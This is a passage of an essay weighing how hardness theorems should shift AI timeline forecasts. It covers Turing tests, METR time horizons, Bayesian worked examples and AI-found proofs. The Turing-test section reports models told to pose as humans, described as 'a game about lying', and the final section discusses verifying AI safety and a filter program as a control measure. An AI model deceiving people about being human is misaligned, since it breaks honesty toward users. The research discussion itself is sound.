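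But Centaur is not a direct test of the Ingenia Theorem. In the formal problem, an output counts as a success if it matches any behaviour a human might show. People sometimes choose one slot machine and sometimes the other, so even a coin flip would always succeed. Van Rooij and Guest also accept that AI may predict people on well-defined tasks like these. Open conversation is closer to what they have in mind.

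### Turing tests

Alan Turing asked whether a judge would mistake a machine for a person as often as the judge would mistake a man for a woman in a similar game. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the familiar figures of five minutes and 70% come from a separate prediction about the year 2000.

PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes the format of a Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025. A judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges judged GPT-4.5 to be the person in 73% of its games when it was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Llama 3.1, given the same role, won 56%. Without a role, GPT-4.5 won 36%. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, won 23%.

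Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A judge who cannot tell the difference would choose it half the time, so GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the real people did. But ELIZA's score shows that some judges were easy to fool. The test also rewards pretence more than competence, and Jones calls it "a game about lying for the models" in UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*.

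Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a machine to do worse in Finnish, because there is less Finnish training data and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. They also set no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. ChatGPT 5.2 still passed, meaning that the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. Of the 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right. The small sample made passing easier, and the results are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about a third to two thirds among judges who make up their minds.

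Other tests still separate machines from people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges listened to spoken dialogues and correctly identified 84% of those between a person and a machine. They also misjudged 30% of the dialogues between two people as involving a machine.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, asked more than 3,800 people to compare written answers to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings. Judges were only slightly better than chance at picking the human answer over GPT-5's. But a simple statistical classifier, using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, told the two apart 92.5% of the time, down from 98.3% for the older GPT-4. GPT-5's answers therefore seemed human partly because the judges missed differences that the classifier detected.

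### Decoys and the theorem's standard

Van Rooij and colleagues, who call current systems decoys, predicted that stricter tests would expose differences between these systems and people. The results from the classifier, the spoken dialogues and Centaur's memory for digits all fit that prediction.

But the theorem only requires a system to do non-negligibly better than chance, so a system can meet that standard and still be easy to tell from a person. There are about 4 × 10⁷¹ possible 50-character replies made from 26 letters and a space. If English carries about one bit of information per character, roughly 10¹⁵ of them are plausible English, so a random string would be an acceptable reply less than once in 10⁵⁶ attempts. A chatbot that gave one acceptable reply in a hundred would be useless, yet it would beat chance by almost one percentage point. GPT-5's answers in the story experiment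 were recognisable partly because they contained fewer typing errors, but a person could also have written an answer without any.

The theorem's defenders can reply that its standard concerns what happens as n, the length of a situation, grows, so no finite experiment can establish that a system's margin over chance stays non-negligible. If a system succeeded 90% of the time in every situation of up to a trillion bits but only at chance in longer ones, its margin would count as negligible. Conversely, a system that failed at every length anyone tested might still have a non-negligible margin at greater lengths.

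This reply defends the theorem, but not the conclusions that van Rooij and colleagues draw about real systems. They say that AI built in the next few decades will not resemble a human mind and that existing systems fail the theorem's low standard. Both claims are about situations of the lengths people actually encounter, so experiments can provide evidence against them. The conversation tests are evidence against the claim about existing systems.

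### Landgrebe and Smith's objection

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the evidence from AI performance for a different reason. They argue that people and their environments are complex systems that never settle into a fixed distribution, so no sample of past behaviour can represent future behaviour. Their argument does not defend van Rooij and colleagues' proof, which assumes that such a distribution exists and that Dr. Ingenia can sample from it perfectly.

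Landgrebe and Smith base their argument on non-ergodicity, which means the average over time for one individual can differ from the average over a population. They illustrate it with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability in each round. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while the typical player has about 52 cents.

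Yet anyone who watches enough rounds of this gamble can learn the two multipliers and their probabilities, although nobody can predict a particular player's fortune. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't make a process unlearnable. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example is much simpler than real complex systems, but they don't prove that the added complexity makes human behaviour impossible to learn.

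Landgrebe and Smith also argue that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one of the many paths that the system could take. One path would be enough for human-level AI, since every person follows only one. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and accept that brains respond well to new situations, so they agree that some physical systems can do this. They deny that anyone could obtain the mathematical models needed to build another such system. But evolution produced brains without a mathematical model, so an explicit model can't be a general requirement.

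Landgrebe and Smith's criticism of benchmarks is stronger. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several models could also reproduce some solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that a flawed test doesn't show that an ability is absent, and that models still make measurable progress on tests designed to prevent memorisation.

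They do make a testable prediction, which is that machines will fail on material absent from their training data. They also acknowledge progress on tests designed to prevent memorisation, which already counts somewhat against that prediction. Progress on programming tests is weaker evidence about human behaviour, though, because a computer can check whether a program works but not whether a joke is in good taste.

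### Observations that would count

For the Ingenia Theorem to yield a similar prediction, its defenders would have to say how long situations must be before they expect learning to become infeasible. Researchers could then collect situations of increasing length, such as conversations lasting five minutes, an hour and a week. People familiar with the background would judge whether a person might have given each response, and the researchers would record how much computation the training took. Both sides would have to agree on the test beforehand, because otherwise the defenders could dismiss any success by calling the test lenient.

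The results would support van Rooij and colleagues if success fell towards chance as conversations got longer, or if each fixed increase in length multiplied the training cost. The results would count against them if success stayed roughly level while training costs rose moderately. Trends in the length of tasks that AI can complete are also relevant, although those tasks measure competence rather than resemblance to people. The Finnish games lasted at least six times as long as Jones and Bergen's, and the machine still passed. This is only weak evidence that length is no obstacle, because the model, the language and the judges also differed.

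## How much a hardness result should change a forecast

Most AI forecasters extrapolate from measurements of what AI systems can do and how quickly developers improve them. A hardness theorem can change such a forecast only by giving a reason to expect the trends not to continue.

### What current forecasts rest on

The best-known measurement comes from METR, a non-profit that gives AI models software tasks and times human experts on the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) put the best horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,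 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the analysis treats human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time. But a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold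 increases.

Performance on tasks with checkable answers may also be a poor guide to performance on other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own research. One extrapolation of METR's trend gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work.

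Forecasters have changed their dates repeatedly this year as new measurements came in. In January, Ajeya Cotra's median guess for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original guess but was measured on different tasks.

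In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to this milestone, or whether any finite one does. They added a second method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

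Lifland, Halstead and colleagues made their largest forecast change in November, after METR had examined research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, the forecasters calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

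Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The most relevant finding for a sceptic who expects computational hardness to slow AI down is that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, as Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). If learning were about to become infeasible, we would expect to see diminishing returns first.

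### Epoch AI's extrapolation from human text

An older forecasting method, the *Direct Approach*, is closer to Dr. Ingenia's task. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published it in 2023. It estimated the computation needed to train a model whose writing a judge could not distinguish from a person's.

Part of a language model's error in predicting human text is unavoidable, because people are not fully predictable. The rest is called excess error. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it determines how quickly an ideal judge can tell the model's text from human text. Suppose the excess is 0.25 per token, in natural-logarithm units. A judge who wants odds of 100 to 1 needs ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of evidence, or about 18 tokens. If better training cuts the excess to 0.0025, the judge needs about 1,800 tokens.

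According to a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, the excess falls as training compute (the number of operations used in training) grows, and is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Fooling the judge for ten times as long therefore takes about 3 million times as much compute. Barnett and Besiroglu treated their estimate as an upper bound because real judges need more text than an ideal one, and a model may be able to do useful work without imitating perfectly.

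The extrapolation goes far beyond the measured range, so it is weak evidence about exactly how much compute is needed. But unlike the Ingenia Theorem, it is about the human distribution itself. In the fit, compute grows polynomially, as the 6.5th power of the text's length, though a fitted curve can't prove that the growth stays polynomial.

### The update rule

Suppose a forecaster wants to know the chance that AI will do some specified job as well as a competent person before the end of 2030. Call this event E, and let T be the statement that a certain hardness theorem is true. On learning T, the forecaster should apply Bayes' rule:

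odds of E after learning T = odds of E before × P(T | E) / P(T | not E)

A theorem is true in every possible future, so the probabilities assigned to it describe what someone who hasn't yet seen the proof should expect. The forecaster compares how surprising the theorem would be if AI were going to arrive early with how surprising it would be if AI were going to arrive late. The theorem lowers the probability of an early arrival only if it would be more surprising in the early case.

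The Ingenia Theorem is that no fast learner succeeds on every samplable distribution. This result would be about equally unsurprising whether a learner succeeds on human data next year or none ever does. Anyone who trusted modern ciphers already believed something very similar.

Prior confidence in a theorem also limits how much its proof can change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster was 95% sure of the theorem before seeing the proof and gave E, the early arrival of AI, a 50% chance. Even if AI arrived early in every case where the theorem was false, learning that the theorem is true could lower the probability of E only to 0.45/0.95, or 47.4%.

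### A worked example

Let B stand for a real barrier, meaning that learning from human behaviour is infeasible at the sizes that matter for the job. Suppose the forecaster starts with these made-up probabilities:

- There is a 10% chance that B is true.
- If B is true, AI arrives early with probability 5%, by some route other than learning from people.
- If B is false, AI arrives early with probability 65%.

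The overall chance of an early arrival is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 65%, or 59%.

Now the forecaster learns of a theorem about all samplable distributions. If the human distribution is hard, some distribution is hard, so we can treat the theorem as certain when B is true. Suppose the forecaster had already given the theorem a 97% chance of being true if B is false. The probability of B then rises from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.97), or 10.3%, and the chance of an early arrival falls from 59.0% to 58.8%.

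If the theorem had turned out false, B would have been false too, and the forecast would have risen to 65%. The two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average 59%, as they must. A forecaster who expects to lower the forecast whatever theorists find has made a mistake.

A different theorem might apply to human behaviour in particular. Let a be the probability that it does, at realistic sizes and with the freedom developers have. B is certain if the theorem applies and stays at 10% if it doesn't.

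| Chance a that the theorem applies | Probability of the barrier B | Chance of early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 59% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 58.5% |
| 10% | 19% | 53.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 32% |
| 90% | 91% | 10.4% |

So a hardness theorem could change a forecast a lot, but how much depends almost entirely on a. Van Rooij and colleagues give no argument that the hard distributions in their proof resemble human behaviour, so a should be close to zero for the Ingenia Theorem. Setting a at 10% because human behaviour might be hard to learn would be a mistake, since the forecaster has already counted that suspicion in the 10% for B. Only an argument that connects the proof to human data can justify a higher value.

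Observations can also change the probability of B. Suppose the forecaster thinks recent progress was four times as likely without a barrier as with one. The odds of B then fall from 1:9 to 1:36, so its probability drops to 2.7% and the chance of an early arrival rises to 63.4%. The factor of four is debatable, since most of the measured progress is in software and the job may require something else, but evidence such as the internal data Naam cites can inform the estimate.

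### Exponential cost and growing compute

Even if a theorem did apply to human data, and the computation needed for learning doubled with each unit of n, progress would continue. If developers' compute grows fourfold a year, the largest n they can handle rises by 2 a year. If better algorithms also cut the required computation by two-thirds each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and the largest n rises by about 3.6 a year.

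The forecast then depends on how far n has to rise. The table assumes that developers can handle n = 100 today, that compute grows fourfold a year, and that algorithms do not improve.

| Cost of learning grows like | Years to reach n = 200 | Years to reach n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 450 |
| 2^(n/10) | 5 | 45 |
| 2^√n | 2 | 11 |
| n³ | 1.5 | 5 |
| n²⁰ | 10 | 33 |

Compute can't grow fourfold a year for 450 years, and probably can't for 50, so the first row would be a barrier if the job needed n = 200. If the job needed only n = 110, the delay would be five years. Theorists would call a running time of 2^(n/10) intractable because it is exponential, but developers would reach n = 200 sooner with it than with a running time of n²⁰, which theorists would call tractable.

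A polynomial running time can also be impractical. At n = 100, an algorithm that took exactly n²⁰ steps would occupy the million-chip data centre from the evolution example for about 300 billion years. The Direct Approach's power of 6.5 is less extreme, but a text ten times as long would take about eleven years of fourfold annual growth in compute. A forecaster should therefore worry more about measurements showing that the required compute rises steeply than about a proof that its growth is not polynomial.

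METR's trend gives some indication of how cost grows with the length of software tasks. A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the time horizon by about ten each year. If each extra hour of task length doubled the cost, going from 1 hour to 27 would have required 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times as much effective compute in under two years. Nothing suggests that compute and algorithms together improved that much, so cost can't have grown that steeply with task length over that range, even allowing for the change of tasks. Cost may still grow exponentially in some other quantity, and no hardness theorem uses hours of human work as its input size n.

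### Perceptrons and the Lighthill report

Critics of AI have appealed to mathematical limits before. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what single-layer neural networks can compute. Its best-known example is exclusive or, the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. A single node that outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t can't compute this rule. The inputs 10 and 01 must give 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. The input 00 must give 0, so t can't be negative. Then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the node wrongly outputs 1 for the input 11.

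Minsky and Papert's proof is correct but applies only to networks with one layer. As Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar stress, it doesn't show that networks with more layers are impossible, and two hidden nodes are enough to compute exclusive or. Minsky and Papert also wrote that they expected the extension to more layers to be sterile, but this was an engineering judgement that no theorem in the book supported. Van Rooij and colleagues' "next few decades" is also an engineering judgement that no theorem supports.

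A 1969 prediction that neural networks would disappoint for twenty years would have been right, mainly because researchers lacked large data sets, fast computers and a widely known way to train networks with several layers. A theorem about single-layer networks was poor evidence about any of these.

In a 1973 report to a government research council, the British mathematician James Lighthill blamed AI's slow progress on combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities a program has to search. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means considering about 1.8 billion sequences. British funding for AI fell sharply after the report.

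Lighthill's diagnosis was a better guide than a worst-case theorem because it described how existing programs failed, but it didn't show what later programs could do. The number of move sequences in chess still grows exponentially with search depth, but alpha–beta pruning, a method already known in 1973, skips moves that can't affect the result. At best, it reduces the 1.8 billion sequences to tens of thousands. Faster computers then searched a little deeper each decade, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

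Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar classify formal barriers by whether a system can represent the right rule, whether training can find it in a feasible time, and whether there are enough data. They expect a "winter regime" when at least two of these barriers bind at once. This is more useful than treating every theorem as a reason to expect progress to stop. But they chose the barriers after the failures had happened, which makes it easy to find ones that fit. Blum and Rivest's theorem on training was as true during the successes after 2012 as in 1988, so a forecaster couldn't have used it alone to tell which period was coming.

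Theorems can also affect timelines if people who control funding believe the theorems rule out progress. A forecaster should count that effect whether or not the theorems support that belief. But AI companies now spend very large sums, so a paper in a psychology journal is unlikely to have much influence on funding.

### Complexity arguments against superintelligence

Other writers have used complexity theory to argue that AI could never become much more capable than people. Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing an intelligence probably grows faster than the intelligence itself. If the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence being designed, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

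The 70% comes from √2/2, and it conflicts with Naam's own starting point. If the difficulty of building intelligence x is x² and an AI of ability 2 can only manage x = √2, then designers of ability 1 could only have managed x = 1. But in the example they built an AI of ability 2. If we set the scale to match that, each designer of ability x can build a successor of ability 2√x:

| Generation | Compute stays the same | Compute doubles each generation |
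|---|---|---|
| Human designers | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 8 |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 16 |

If compute is fixed, improvement slows and intelligence never passes 4. This agrees with a follow-up post in which Naam found that growth levels off for almost any difficulty that rises faster than linearly. If compute doubles every generation and counts in the same way as the designer's ability, intelligence doubles every generation too. So the conclusion depends at least as much on resources as on the difficulty of the problem.

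Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to Naam and similar writers by breaking their argument into five steps: intelligent agents mostly need to solve NP-hard problems; they can solve these only at small sizes; the best agent can therefore handle only slightly larger ones; doing so brings only slightly greater rewards; and those extra rewards have small long-term effects. Gwern thinks every step is doubtful or false.

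The first link fails because people rarely need exact answers to arbitrary instances. Researchers have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities, and a route within 0.05% of the shortest for a world map of 1.9 million cities. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse puts markings on the floor so that its robots don't need to see as well as people do. The claim about slightly larger problems leaves out constant factors, since two agents whose running times grow at the same exponential rate can still differ in speed by a factor of thousands.

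Gwern is most persuasive about how gains in problem size translate into reward. In a contest, a small advantage can decide who wins. A chess program that looks two moves further ahead than its opponent has hardly reduced the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill described, but it may win nearly every game. Nathan Myhrvold, whom Gwern also quotes, argued that computationally hard problems would always leave work for people. Yet he cited chess and Go as AI's most impressive achievements, and both games are computationally hard when generalised to boards of any size.

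Gwern concludes that a single false premise destroys the argument, which is true if the argument is meant as a proof. A weaker version could still give some reason to expect slower growth, because some useful tasks do take a great deal of computation and have no good approximation. Anyone defending that version would have to identify those tasks and say how much an AI's influence would depend on them. Even a successful defense wouldn't change the forecast date for human-level AI.

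### The results of October 2026

In October 2026 theorists learned that several problems were easier than they had assumed and that others were harder. Both kinds of result came largely from AI.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Simple methods take about n² steps, and many theorists had assumed that no algorithm could reduce the exponent. They had also assumed that no algorithm could reduce the exponent of 3 for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and they simplified and strengthened it.

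The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method is faster by a factor of n^0.0008, where n is the length of the list. That is 1.7% for a list of a billion numbers, and the method doesn't become twice as fast until n has 377 digits. Theorists had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems need roughly quadratic or cubic time. Those arguments no longer have a valid premise, but no engineer's program became noticeably faster.

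The same week, an OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. In a unique game, every node of a network needs a label, and each link specifies exactly which label at one end goes with each label at the other. If all the links can be satisfied at once, the problem is easy, because choosing one label fixes all the labels connected to it. The conjecture was that it is NP-hard to tell networks where 99% of the links can be satisfied from those where at most 1% can, once there are enough possible labels. (The same holds for percentages even closer to 100 and 0.)

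Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* explains that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation is NP-hard. One example is vertex cover, which can be used to delete as few measurements as possible so that no two of those left contradict each other. An analyst can repeatedly pick a remaining contradiction and delete both measurements, which never removes more than twice the smallest possible number. Guaranteeing 1.99 times the smallest number is now proven to be NP-hard, a result that previously depended on an unproved conjecture. But an analyst with an ordinary database can still often do much better than twice the minimum.

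The two results have opposite implications for the limits of algorithms, so a forecaster who counted worst-case theorems as evidence would move timelines slightly earlier for 3SUM and later for unique games. The fact that AI produced both proofs matters far more for AI timelines. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had given AI a 20% chance of settling a question of this importance by the end of 2026 if human-level AI was coming early, and a 4% chance if it was coming late. Such a result would multiply the odds of early human-level AI by 5, raising a 59% forecast to 88%. The proof that certain approximations are NP-hard would therefore have made early AI seem much more likely, because AI found it.

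These numbers are only illustrative, and the right update may be smaller. Training by trial and error works unusually well in mathematics because a computer can check a proof, and METR's results on judgement suggest that other abilities lag behind. The forecaster also shouldn't multiply by 5 again for each further theorem, because the proofs came from similar systems and one success made the others much less surprising.

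### A checklist

Someone who meets a new hardness theorem can decide how much it should change a forecast by asking these questions:

1. Could a system fail at the theorem's task and still meet the forecast's definition?
2. Who or what chooses the inputs, and are the theorem's hard cases common among them?
3. Does the theorem still hold if developers use larger programs, worked solutions, questions to people or outside tools?
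4. At the size developers actually face, how large is the cost, and how many years of growth in compute would cover it?
5. How confident was the forecaster that the theorem was true, and would it have been more surprising if AI was coming early?
6. Do the trends behind the forecast already include the slowdown, and is there a reason for it to get worse?

A hardness result should count heavily against a forecast that by 2035 a model will learn to predict AES outputs under an unknown key from examples alone, because the model would have to succeed at exactly the task that cryptographers believe is infeasible. No foreseeable growth in compute would allow a search through every key, so the probability should be close to zero, with a small allowance for someone breaking the cipher. The same result is irrelevant to a forecast that AI will write cryptographic software as well as a professional,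 because professionals can't predict those outputs either.

In route planning, a forecaster does better by ignoring the hardness result. Finding the shortest route through a set of stops is NP-hard, but a delivery company only needs a good route through real streets, and existing methods already find one. The result would matter if the company had promised to find the shortest route on any map a customer might construct.

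A hardness result should also change a forecast more when an adversary picks the inputs. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, needs about 28 million comparisons for a million items in random order. A simple version that always compares against the first item needs about 500 billion if the list is already sorted. This may never matter on ordinary data, but an attacker who wants to overload a server can keep sending sorted lists, so a forecast that the server will stay up should use the worst case. The programmer can often remove the attacker's advantage by choosing the comparison items at random, which brings the expected number back to about 28 million for every list.

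Safety guarantees can be worst-case by definition. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, counts an AI as safe only if someone has proved that no possible input makes it cause catastrophic harm, so one unsafe input is enough to refute the claim of safety. Yao argues that checking this is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Random testing is a poor substitute for proof. About 3 billion tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that fewer than one random input in a billion is unsafe, but an attacker would search for the unsafe ones.

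Yao's result is a good reason to lower the probability that developers will soon have a fast method for proving any large network safe on every input. Yao goes too far in concluding that perfectly safe AI is logically impossible, because a developer doesn't have to verify an arbitrary network. If a small program stands between the AI and a machine and passes on only commands from a short approved list, engineers can check that program and the list without analysing the network. The difficulty of proving a system safe also doesn't delay when someone builds it.
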